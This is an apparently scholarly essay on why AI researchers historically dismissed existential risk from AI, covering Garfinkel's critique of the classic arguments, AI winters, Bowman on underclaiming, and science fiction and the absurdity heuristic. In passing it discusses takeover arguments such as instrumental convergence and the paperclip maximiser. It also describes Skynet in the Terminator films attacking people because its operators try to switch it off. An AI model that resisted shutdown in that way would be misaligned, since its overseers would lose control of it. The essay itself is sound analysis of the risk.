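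Richards and colleagues denied that existential risk from AI belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, though they did not want research on it to stop. Their main reason was that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without people only after they had automated everything from mining to the construction of data centres, and each step towards that point would give them a chance to notice the danger and intervene. Richards and colleagues compared the risk to an asteroid strike, a real threat on which society spends little because it has more pressing problems.

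Astronomers can estimate that a collision with a large asteroid is unlikely because they have found and tracked most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. Nobody has similar observations for advanced AI, so the asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it seems.

The premise also poorly explains why earlier researchers paid the risk so little attention. It concerns a choice between work on extinction and work on surveillance, bias or unemployment, but most machine-learning researchers did neither and were trying to make their systems perform better. If they had set the distant risk aside to focus on nearer harms, many more of them would have been working on those harms.

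### Gaps in the arguments

Brooks's 2014 article was mostly about malevolent machines, which would need both intentions and a deep understanding of people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk, replied that the article missed Nick Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on malice. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Brooks with dispelling common myths about current AI, but complains that the debate had become a "referendum" on what people associated with the word "AI".

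Three years later Brooks did discuss machines with the wrong goals. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, so it turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Brooks thought such a machine could never exist, because one clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. But understanding a harm is different from wanting to avoid it, since a confidence trickster knows he is harming his victims and does it anyway.

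He had two better objections. The first was that people who imagine a technology far beyond today's do not know its limits, so they can credit it with any power they like, and no evidence can refute their claims. He called this "imagining magic". It is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about superintelligence, but not knowing a machine's limits is no reason to think it safe. His second objection was that such stories place a single superintelligent machine in a world otherwise like our own. He wrote that people would first meet many machines that were less capable and merely annoying, and would adapt to them.

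Ben Garfinkel developed this last objection much more carefully. He was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so he almost certainly knew the arguments. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) argued for measured scepticism. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a long interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, which he said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* he had recorded about a year earlier. He criticised three steps in the classic arguments, chiefly those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

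He doubted that progress would be sudden. The classic arguments often imagine a "brain in a box", a single system that quickly becomes far more capable than people while the rest of the world still has only narrow AI. If abilities instead improve gradually across many systems, people should see weaker systems misbehave and have time to correct the problem.

He also questioned what follows from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. That may be true of possible machines, but engineers shape a system's goals and abilities together. A cleaning robot that cared only about removing dust might tear up the cushions, and its makers would not consider it competent until they had fixed that. They would therefore have to make some progress on its goals to make it useful at all.

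He criticized instrumental convergence on similar grounds. Even if most possible goals would lead a capable machine to seek power, developers do not pick goals at random. Most possible arrangements of an aircraft's parts would not fly, but we can infer very little from that about the aircraft engineers build.

Garfinkel thought the classic arguments were too weak to justify how heavily people had relied on them, but he did not conclude that the risk was negligible or that safety work should stop. He also warned that a community that had overlooked these problems for years should trust its judgment of newer arguments less. Some defenders replied that the old theses were sound but that people had applied them too directly to the real world. On this view, the theses still support a case for concern when combined with premises about how developers train AI. That reply may save the conclusion,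 but it implies that the earlier arguments were incomplete.

A gap in an argument can justify a researcher's doubts only if the researcher had some sense of it. The 2016 survey suggests that many did. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely a tenfold speed-up in technological progress would be once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. Two years before Garfinkel's talk, respondents already doubted the sudden jump, but most did not rule out the slower version.

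Littman had attacked the same step in 2015 in Live Science's *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*. He praised Bostrom's account of current technology but argued that an intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science". This claim was much stronger than Garfinkel's, and stronger than most survey respondents would have accepted. The gaps were a good reason to give the classic scenario a lower probability than Bostrom's readers often did, but not to treat it as impossible.

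### Why a distant danger can need early work

Work on the dangers of human-level AI might need to start early even if the technology was decades away. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act.

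The same reasoning applies to the survey's forecasts. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 20 years of research. A respondent in 2016 who gave such AI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years should have seen at least a 10% chance that the research would not finish in time, even if it began immediately. Waiting for clear signs that AI was close would have raised that chance.

Russell's example assumes that astronomers have already calculated the asteroid's path. Nobody in 2010 knew as much about where AI was heading, and work on the wrong design might have been wasted. His argument therefore justifies some researchers starting early, but not most of the field abandoning its existing work.

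Russell also answered Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He argued that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but people are already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what it would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

Long timelines are also a much better excuse for inattention than for ridicule or confident denial. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2080 can reasonably spend a career on speech recognition and never read Bostrom. But that researcher has not done the reading needed to justify telling the public that the danger is imaginary. Brooks did much more than set the question aside when he called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" in 2014. Russell warned against such confidence by citing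 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### Three ways of being wrong

People who say that researchers got AI risk wrong may mean that a belief was false, that it was unreasonable, or that the field put its effort in the wrong place. These are different errors, as a homeowner's beliefs about fire show. If she thinks her house won't burn down this year, she is probably right and has good reason to think so, but going without insurance may still be a bad decision. If a fault that no inspector could have found then starts a fire, her belief was false but reasonable. If she has smelled burning for a week and done nothing, her belief is unreasonable even if the house survives.

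The researchers' beliefs about dates are the easiest to check, and several were false. But a false belief is not always the result of faulty reasoning. Brooks observed in 2017 that nobody had been able to predict the success of deep learning, and a lack of evidence is enough to explain why. Whether AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe is still in dispute, so an explanation of why researchers believed this cannot assume that they were wrong.

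An error theory is most useful where a belief was unreasonable, because something must then have kept researchers from responding to evidence or arguments available to them. Whether dismissing the risk was unreasonable depends on the year and the attitude. Inattention in 1990 needs no special explanation. By 2016, a researcher who was sure that the danger was centuries away was much more confident than colleagues who knew the same technology, and one who laughed at the subject without having studied it was not weighing evidence. If researchers made no error and were simply following the evidence, they should have become more worried as AI improved and human-level systems looked closer.

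The field could have put its effort in the wrong place even if most researchers had reasonable beliefs. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within 15 years and a 5% chance that such AI, if it ever arrived, would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about one in 200 that such AI would arrive by 2031 and turn out that badly. The figure is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions and assumes that an early arrival would be no more dangerous than a late one. But people spend a great deal to prevent much smaller disasters that are about as likely.

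According to AI Impacts, nearly half of the respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 11% thought it already had too much. The question about these researchers is why their field did so little safety research when so many of them supported it. The answer would have to cover what researchers could get funding and credit for, and who they expected to do the work, rather than why they held a mistaken view.

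## Backlash against hype after the AI winters

One common explanation is historical. The pioneers of AI promised thinking machines within a generation and failed to build them, so funders withdrew. People in the field call these periods of collapsed funding and reputation "AI winters". Researchers protected themselves by claiming less and working on narrow tasks where they could measure progress. After that, anyone who talked about human-level AI sounded unserious, including those who argued that it might cause a catastrophe. David Krueger gave a short version of this account when he wrote that waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012.

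Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. Funders may have cut budgets for other reasons, and researchers may have turned to narrow tasks because they had failed to solve the general problem. The last step also doesn't necessarily follow, since a person can think that human-level AI is far off and still think it dangerous.

### How extreme the early promises were

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. That happened in 1997, thirty years late. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do".

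Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such forecasts to their original sources in a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon, for example, qualified his forecast by saying that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving machinery or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser also doubted a famous quotation that *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT in 1970, which predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained a careless error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

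The context softens Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another statement from 1960, in which Simon expected machines to be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Minsky also made a bold prediction in his own published work, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

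But Simon and Minsky did not speak for everyone. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications said nothing about how soon human-level AI would arrive. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Grace (2015) remarked in *Michie and overoptimism* that these respondents don't seem especially optimistic. However, the field had already had some disappointments by 1972, so the poll cannot show what researchers believed in 1960.

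*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 forecasts that Rodney Brooks later cited. It reported that experts contradicted one another, and that their dates looked much like those of non-experts and of earlier forecasters who had already been proved wrong. This seemed to show that experts had learned nothing from the early failures. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) later traced the similarity between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The contradictions among experts remain, and they are a good reason to distrust any single date.

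The study is a poor guide to how extreme the early hype was, because such collections contain few early forecasts. In a similar collection that Muehlhauser examined, only 5 of 65 came from the first AI scientists. AI Impacts found that, except for the very oldest, older and newer predictions had similar distributions. The evidence fits a picture in which a small group of famous men promised far too much for about fifteen years, while most of their colleagues made no promises.

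### Why the money went

The first large cut came in 1966, when the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after an official panel reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was in prospect. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the council wanted a general view of the field because it was receiving more and more applications for funding, but Haigh says it wanted grounds for withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of research on the brain, but he opposed funding attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The council published his report in 1973, and British support for AI shrank.

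American funding tightened at about the same time, only partly because of failed promises. Congress had also become uneasy during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities. In 1973 it barred ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for most American AI research, from supporting work without a direct military use.

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that these cuts never amounted to a winter for the whole field. They fell on a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. Membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. At least 64% of the 1978 members had therefore joined after Lighthill's report, and most of them can't have had grants to lose. Membership figures don't measure morale or reputation, but they make it hard to believe that losing funding in the 1970s shaped a generation of researchers.

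Nobody seriously disputes that the second AI winter happened. In the early 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules engineers have drawn from interviews with specialists. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the showpiece was a program that turned customers' orders into working computer configurations. Digital Equipment Corporation, which owned it, said that this and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other firms could afford anything similar. The market collapsed. The Pentagon had also spent heavily on AI, and at the end of 1987 it gave up on its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle.

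The promises that failed in the 1980s were mostly about profitable software for narrow jobs. Muehlhauser looked for signs that the boom had also been about human-level AI and found very few. The failure of a program for configuring computers is weak evidence about whether a machine will ever match people at most tasks, and weaker evidence about whether such a machine would be safe. If the second winter discredited the ideas of human-level AI and its dangers, it did so because they shared the name "artificial intelligence" with the products that had disappointed customers.

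### How human-level AI became an awkward subject

The collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. He knew of others that the collectors had missed, but he still thought that few experts discussed the possibility in those years. When reporters asked John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, when it would arrive, he gave noncommittal ranges such as "five to 500 years".

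Embarrassment was part of the mood. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a funny and severe paper about his colleagues' habits. He wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In a blog post of the same title, Paine (2009) summarises the paper's message as a warning that AI would lose its credibility through sloppy thinking. One of McDermott's targets was the practice of giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND", which let its author assume what he needed to prove. This was good advice, but a researcher could follow all of it and still think about where the field was going.

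Eight years later, at the height of the expert-systems boom, McDermott chaired a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at the field's main American conference. He described a worst case in which every startup failed, all funding for AI disappeared, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter". The panel's opening questions, as printed in AI Magazine (1985), included what each researcher should do to make sure they survived. Researchers were worrying about the effects of hype even before the crash.

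Some of the renaming did happen. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, programmers went on building rule-based systems under the label "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999. Brooks, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about the risk, complained that nobody talked about replicating all of human intelligence any more and described "a retreat into specialized subproblems". He regretted the retreat, so his scepticism can't simply be a product of it.

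By the 2000s, the researchers who still wanted to build a machine with the full range of human abilities called their goal "artificial general intelligence", and in 2008 they held the first of a series of conferences on it. They probably needed a new term because "artificial intelligence", which had meant much the same thing in 1956, no longer did. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, people who had attended one of these conferences were far more worried about an existential catastrophe than the most-cited AI authors were. This gap would be expected if work on human-level AI had moved out of the mainstream and the worried people had moved with it. But such conferences attract people who already think human-level AI matters, so the gap might have existed without any winter.

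Technical failure also explains much of the retreat. Muehlhauser quotes Nils Nilsson, who recalled that AI turned from general problem-solving to expert programs in the 1970s, partly because building general systems was "very hard". Programs that worked in a simulated world of toy blocks failed outside it because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Researchers who stopped working on a problem they could not solve may have felt no shame about it. Supporting the backlash theory would take further evidence, such as examples of researchers avoiding the subject when they had something useful to say.

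### Underclaiming in 2021

The best evidence that a reaction to hype can go too far comes from long after the AI winters. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who worked on natural language processing at New York University, argued that researchers in his field were so anxious to avoid hype that they often "underclaimed", making their best systems sound worse than they were.

Bowman's clearest example begins with a 2017 paper that altered the passages in a reading-comprehension test in a way that confused machines but not people. The score of the best system it studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current technology. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer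 of 2019, and five examined only BERT, a 2018 model. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a very similar design scored 96%.

Bowman thought this habit of understating what present systems can do would keep people from seeing dangerous ones coming, and he quoted Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars as an example of the complacency he feared. He took the risk of AI catastrophe seriously himself, which might have made him quicker to notice this kind of mistake. But readers can check his citations without sharing his worries, so his evidence does not presuppose that the researchers were wrong about the risk.

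Bowman's paper gives much less support to the idea that the backlash came from the AI winters. He never mentioned them and blamed the hype of his own time. Some of the delay he found had innocent causes, since careful analysis takes years and researchers like to use models whose behaviour others have already documented. He called it "rational" to be extremely sceptical of good results in a field where impressive test scores are usually followed by disappointment. He noted that reviewers already object to exaggerated claims of success, and urged them to hold negative claims to the same standard. Where they don't, authors have a reason to understate what systems can do, even if the AI winters have no influence on them.

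Researchers who underclaimed in public did not necessarily dismiss the risk in private. When Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed the same field the following spring, more than a third of active researchers thought an AI catastrophe was plausible.

### Whether those who lived through it were warier

If failed hype made researchers dismissive, those who suffered from it should have been more dismissive than those who arrived later. A good test would be to survey researchers on when they entered the field, what they worked on, when they expected human-level AI and how dangerous they thought it would be, then compare veterans with newcomers who gave similar dates for human-level AI. Otherwise, veterans might seem less worried only because they had learned to expect slow progress.

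Müller and Bostrom's poll allows a much rougher comparison of older and younger researchers. The most-cited authors it surveyed were probably older on average than the members of the Greek AI association, because citations take years to accumulate. The two groups gave the worst outcome nearly the same average probability. Both were too small to prove much, but their answers give no sign that veterans were less concerned.

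Neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI, are a useful case because their winter was the longest. After Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969, funding for them dwindled to almost nothing. By the early 1980s a leading textbook dismissed them in two sentences, and they stayed marginal until the 2010s. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were among those who kept working on them. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, while LeCun has repeatedly ridiculed the idea. Ng, who made the best-known joke about the risk, began his research career after the expert-systems crash. Four people are weak evidence, and anyone who spent decades on an unfashionable method probably cared less than most about what colleagues thought. Still, these researchers came to different views of the risk despite their shared history of neglect.

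A defender of the theory can reply that students learned their caution from supervisors. There is some evidence for this in the work of the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes. Crevier wrote that older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming when money returned in the 1980s. If the attitude spread this way, veterans and newcomers would share it, and finding no difference by age could not count against the theory. Comparing countries might work better. According to Communications of the ACM, AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. If the theory is right, researchers trained there then should have been less inclined to laugh at human-level AI than Americans of the same age, although the two groups would also differ in many other ways.

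### The years before the winters

The main problem with this theory is that researchers neglected the risk before the first AI winter. Between 1956 and 1973, some of the most powerful people in the field expected human-level AI in their lifetimes, and talking about it did not harm their careers. If embarrassment later kept researchers from studying the dangers, these optimists should have studied them, but with very few exceptions they did not.

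Two mathematicians were the main exceptions. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might give a machine the wrong purpose and realize this too late, because the machine could act faster than they could intervene. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described the intelligence explosion and guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. But his famous paper on "ultraintelligent" machines is mostly about how to build one, and mentions only briefly that the human race might become redundant.

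Other researchers set the matter aside for reasons similar to those given fifty years later. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked what people would do if machines became smarter and started to take over. He answered that the problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Shannon had not experienced a funding collapse, and based his view on what the machines could do.

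In June 1972, just as the mood was changing, Michie brought ten men, most of them AI researchers, to a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The men listed dangers that included a "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and cut-throat international competition. They signed a conclusion that called for no action, on the grounds that the technology needed more time to develop. McCarthy, who attended, thought it was too early to speculate.

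Powell considers that excuse disingenuous, since the participants had just spent several days speculating. She attributes their caution partly to the threat to their funding. Michie knew that Lighthill's report was coming, and a programme about threats grew to include a long list of benefits between his first proposal and the meeting. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that pressure on the field softened what researchers said about its dangers, but it is circumstantial and mainly concerns Michie, whose laboratory was the one at risk. McCarthy had a different motive, because he expected AI to help people choose better policies. Powell says that historians still need to work out how the two influences combined.

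Michie stayed interested after the funding disappeared. He warned in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) that city dwellers might come to depend on systems nobody could understand or control, and he suggested audits of computer programs as one safeguard. He tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. His colleagues' indifference in those years fits the backlash theory, but a participant in the 1972 meeting had already told him soon afterwards that there was little support for continuing.

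The early researchers were also quick to dismiss outsiders. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, AI researchers hardly responded, and those who did often misrepresented him. Muehlhauser read the original and judged Dreyfus largely right. Dreyfus argued that AI would progress more slowly than its founders expected, so researchers dismissed him for being too pessimistic about the technology. They were already ignoring outside criticism while they were confident, before the AI winters, so the winters did not start the habit.

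The winters therefore cannot explain why AI researchers neglected the risk at first. They might explain why the neglect lasted, or why it turned into scorn. Opinion may have hardened between 1972, when Michie's respondents were split over whether the risk of a takeover was negligible or substantial, and 2009, when the AAAI panel was sceptical overall. But a poll and a panel are hard to compare, and nobody asked both groups the same question. A defender could also argue that faith in progress kept researchers from worrying before 1973 and embarrassment did so afterwards. That is possible, but a single cause that operated in both periods, such as professional rewards for making machines work, would explain the same facts more simply.

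### A lesson or an overreaction

Researchers were right to learn something from the failed forecasts. A missed deadline on its own makes arrival in the next period more likely, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 1960 someone gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 1980, a 30% chance of arriving between 1980 and 2030, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. If it hasn't arrived by 1980, the other two possibilities keep their 30-to-40 ratio, so the chance of arrival by 2030 rises from 30% to 30 out of 70, or about 43%.

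Learning that the problem is harder than it seemed could lower the figure. AI researchers learned this in the 1970s, when programs that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. It was reasonable for them to push their dates back, distrust impressive demonstrations and discount the next confident forecast. But they did not have to stop discussing human-level AI, and the failures were not evidence about what such a machine would do, since nobody had built one.

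Researchers who drew a reasonable lesson from the AI winters should respond to new evidence differently from those who overreacted. The first group would give wide ranges of dates, move them earlier when systems improved, and be able to say what result would change their minds. The second would keep citing old failures after new systems had overcome them, demand stronger evidence for progress than for its absence, and treat an interest in human-level AI as a sign of poor judgement whatever the arguments for it. Bowman found clear cases of researchers citing failures that newer systems had overcome. The anonymous forecasts from 2016 look more like the reasonable lesson, since some were too early and others too late. The best way to tell the two reactions apart would be to compare what the same researchers said in public and predicted in private, before and after a surprising advance.

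## Science fiction and the absurdity heuristic

Science fiction, like failed hype, could make human-level AI an awkward subject. Warnings that machines might turn on people resembled the plot of *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. David Krueger listed this association among his colleagues' reasons for dismissing the risk.

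People who give this explanation often fail to distinguish two claims. The social claim is that the subject was so closely associated with films that researchers lost credibility by raising it, whatever the merits of their argument. The cognitive claim is that the idea sounded so strange that researchers rejected it without examining the reasons for it. Researchers who feared for their reputations might worry in private and say nothing in public, while those who found the idea absurd should give it a probability near zero even in an anonymous survey.

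### The Terminator problem

The evidence for the social claim consists mostly of quotations. The leading researchers on the AAAI's 2009 panel were sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", according to a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces. One expert who declined to answer Alexander Kruel's questions thought the subject was best left to science-fiction writers. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people concerned about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Yampolskiy suggests, as a likely guess, that sensational press coverage gave many AI researchers a "Terminator-aversion".

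These remarks show that researchers associated the risk with science fiction, but not that the association caused them to dismiss it. Someone who already thinks an idea is silly may mention the Terminator to mock it. The panel's phrase was also partly descriptive, because Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the idea of a coming "singularity", was a science-fiction novelist as well as a computer scientist. In the 2016 survey, only seven of the 74 researchers who described other people's misunderstandings of AI mentioned fiction.

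People who worried about the risk believed that the Terminator films were hurting their cause. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangers, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on the risk. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, quotes Piper and argues that people worried about AI risk disown the comparison mainly because they fear sounding silly. In the films, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second film because its operators try to switch it off. This motive is close to the argument from instrumental convergence and involves no hatred of humanity.

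skluug also makes a point that is awkward for the social explanation. People find the plot silly in large part because it has an AI exterminating humanity (the time travel doesn't help). If so, the strangeness of the idea came first, and describing the danger without mentioning the film would not have made it much more respectable.

Fiction did not always embarrass AI researchers. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control eventually, and he cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Grba (2025) notes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science-fiction writers have inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and that some college courses use their work to teach AI. People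 with these tastes seem unlikely to have rejected an idea merely because a novelist had used it. If the association with fiction did become damaging, that probably happened after the AI winters, when researchers wanted to look like sober engineers.

Grba is himself a critic of research on existential risk, and his paper combines the science-fiction association with real arguments. He complains that Nick Bostrom's work is full of science-fictional tropes, and he objects that software built to pursue one goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Readers can assess the second objection, which Bostrom answers with instrumental convergence, but the complaint about tropes has no bearing on whether either of them is right.

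### What the absurdity heuristic is

The cognitive explanation comes from a 2007 blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI would be dangerous. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good answer quickly. Psychologists had already identified the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they expect. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) describes an experiment in which students bet on sequences of colours rolled with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. 65% chose a sequence that was identical to one of the other options except for an extra green roll at the start. The longer sequence looked more like the die, but it could only come up if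 the shorter one did too.

Yudkowsky proposed that the absurdity heuristic is the converse of the representativeness heuristic. The less an outcome resembles what we expect from a situation, the less probable it seems, so we reject stories in which eggs unscramble themselves, water flows uphill or machines think. He speculated that the brain might have separate machinery for detecting absurdity, and that it reacts most strongly to signs of a bad plan or a swindle. We object much more forcefully to a man who says a little blue man will bring us a pot of gold in return for our wallet than to one who says only that he saw a little blue man in the street. Yudkowsky thought that predictions about future technology provoked the more forceful objection. He reported no experiments on any of this, so the mechanism remains a plausible conjecture, although the representativeness heuristic it is modelled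 on is well studied.

He did not regard the shortcut as a mistake in itself, since the vast majority of objects really do fall down. It becomes a bias, in his account, under three conditions:

- We know the underlying laws, and a calculation from them should overrule appearances. Someone who can work out that a helium balloon will rise has no business being swayed by how odd it looks.
- We have abstract information, such as the results of a study, that should count for more than a surface impression.
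- The subject changes so much that its surface appearance is a poor guide. Yudkowsky put the world fifty years from now in this category.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter adds two more ways in which people might misjudge an unprecedented catastrophe. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and since nobody remembers a human extinction, people may underestimate the chance of one. Fiction may have the opposite effect. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. Yudkowsky argued that if an obviously irrelevant number can shift people's estimates, a whole film should shift them more, and he complained that journalists recalled the Terminator as though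 it were a historical case.

On that account, the films should have made people too ready to believe in a war with robots. According to the error theory, they made researchers too ready to dismiss the risk. Both effects could occur in different people, but anyone who blames fiction for both the public's fears and the experts' lack of fear needs to explain why it affected the two groups so differently.

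### A pandemic and a chain reaction

Pandemics are a good test of the social claim because they are common in novels and films. Epidemiologists advised the makers of *Contagion* (2011), a film about a lethal new virus, and suffered no obvious loss of standing. People already knew that pandemics happen, since the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions. Fiction about a danger therefore does not discredit it on its own, though it might when the audience knows of the danger only from fiction.

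Atomic bombs also appeared in fiction first. H. G. Wells described them in *The World Set Free* (1914), which Leo Szilard read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Early in 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, Szilard wanted the physicist Enrico Fermi to take the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium seriously. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Yudkowsky cites the exchange as a warning to experts, because Fermi considered the possibility too remote to be worth investigating.

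Szilard's later account of the episode complicates that lesson. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi doubted whether splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed to keep the reaction going, and his doubt had nothing to do with Wells's novel. Within weeks Fermi and Szilard were running experiments to find out. In December 1942 Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor.

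The absurdity heuristic doesn't explain Fermi's "Nuts!", because nobody gives a probability of 10% to something they find absurd. If Fermi made a mistake, it was treating 10% as small enough to ignore. Many machine-learning researchers seem to have been in the same position. Their median answer in the 2016 and 2022 surveys was 5%, which is far too high for an idea they thought was nonsense. The heuristic explains Pat Hayes's answer of zero much better.

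### Laughing at asteroids

Astronomers who warned that an asteroid might hit the Earth called the ridicule they met the "giggle factor". The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes Don Yeomans, then head of NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, who remembered people laughing and asking, "Yeah, when was the last time?" Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) gives the fullest account, but Chapman was not a neutral witness. He is a planetary scientist who took part in many of the events and thought the hazard deserved more study.

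The idea that an asteroid could hit the Earth was already old when people began to laugh at it. In 1932 astronomers found the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit, and in 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard wrote about what would happen if one hit the Earth. In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out how to deal with an asteroid on a collision course, but nothing came of it. Novelists took up the subject in the 1970s, and a bad film called *Meteor* followed in 1979.

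Meanwhile, physical evidence of impacts accumulated. Eugene Shoemaker and others showed that impacts had formed Meteor Crater in Arizona and several similar craters, which geologists had long disputed. Scientists used rocks from the Apollo missions to date the Moon's surface, and counted its craters to estimate how often large objects strike the Earth and the Moon. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their collaborators attributed the extinction of the dinosaurs to an asteroid about six miles wide. In 1991 geologists recognised a huge crater in the Yucatán as the probable site. By then, Chapman writes, estimates of the present danger were robust and not very different from those of several decades earlier. He put the chance of an object more than a kilometre wide hitting the Earth at about one in a thousand per century.

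Much of the ridicule that Chapman records came after most of this evidence was available. In 1988 he and David Morrison offered a paper on the modern hazard to a conference on mass extinctions. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would disrupt a rational discussion of past extinctions, but then gave them space for a poster. Columnists and humorists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle when he expressed concern about the hazard in a speech. *Science* declined to send an article by Chapman and Morrison to reviewers and never explained why to their satisfaction. *Nature* published the article in early 1994.

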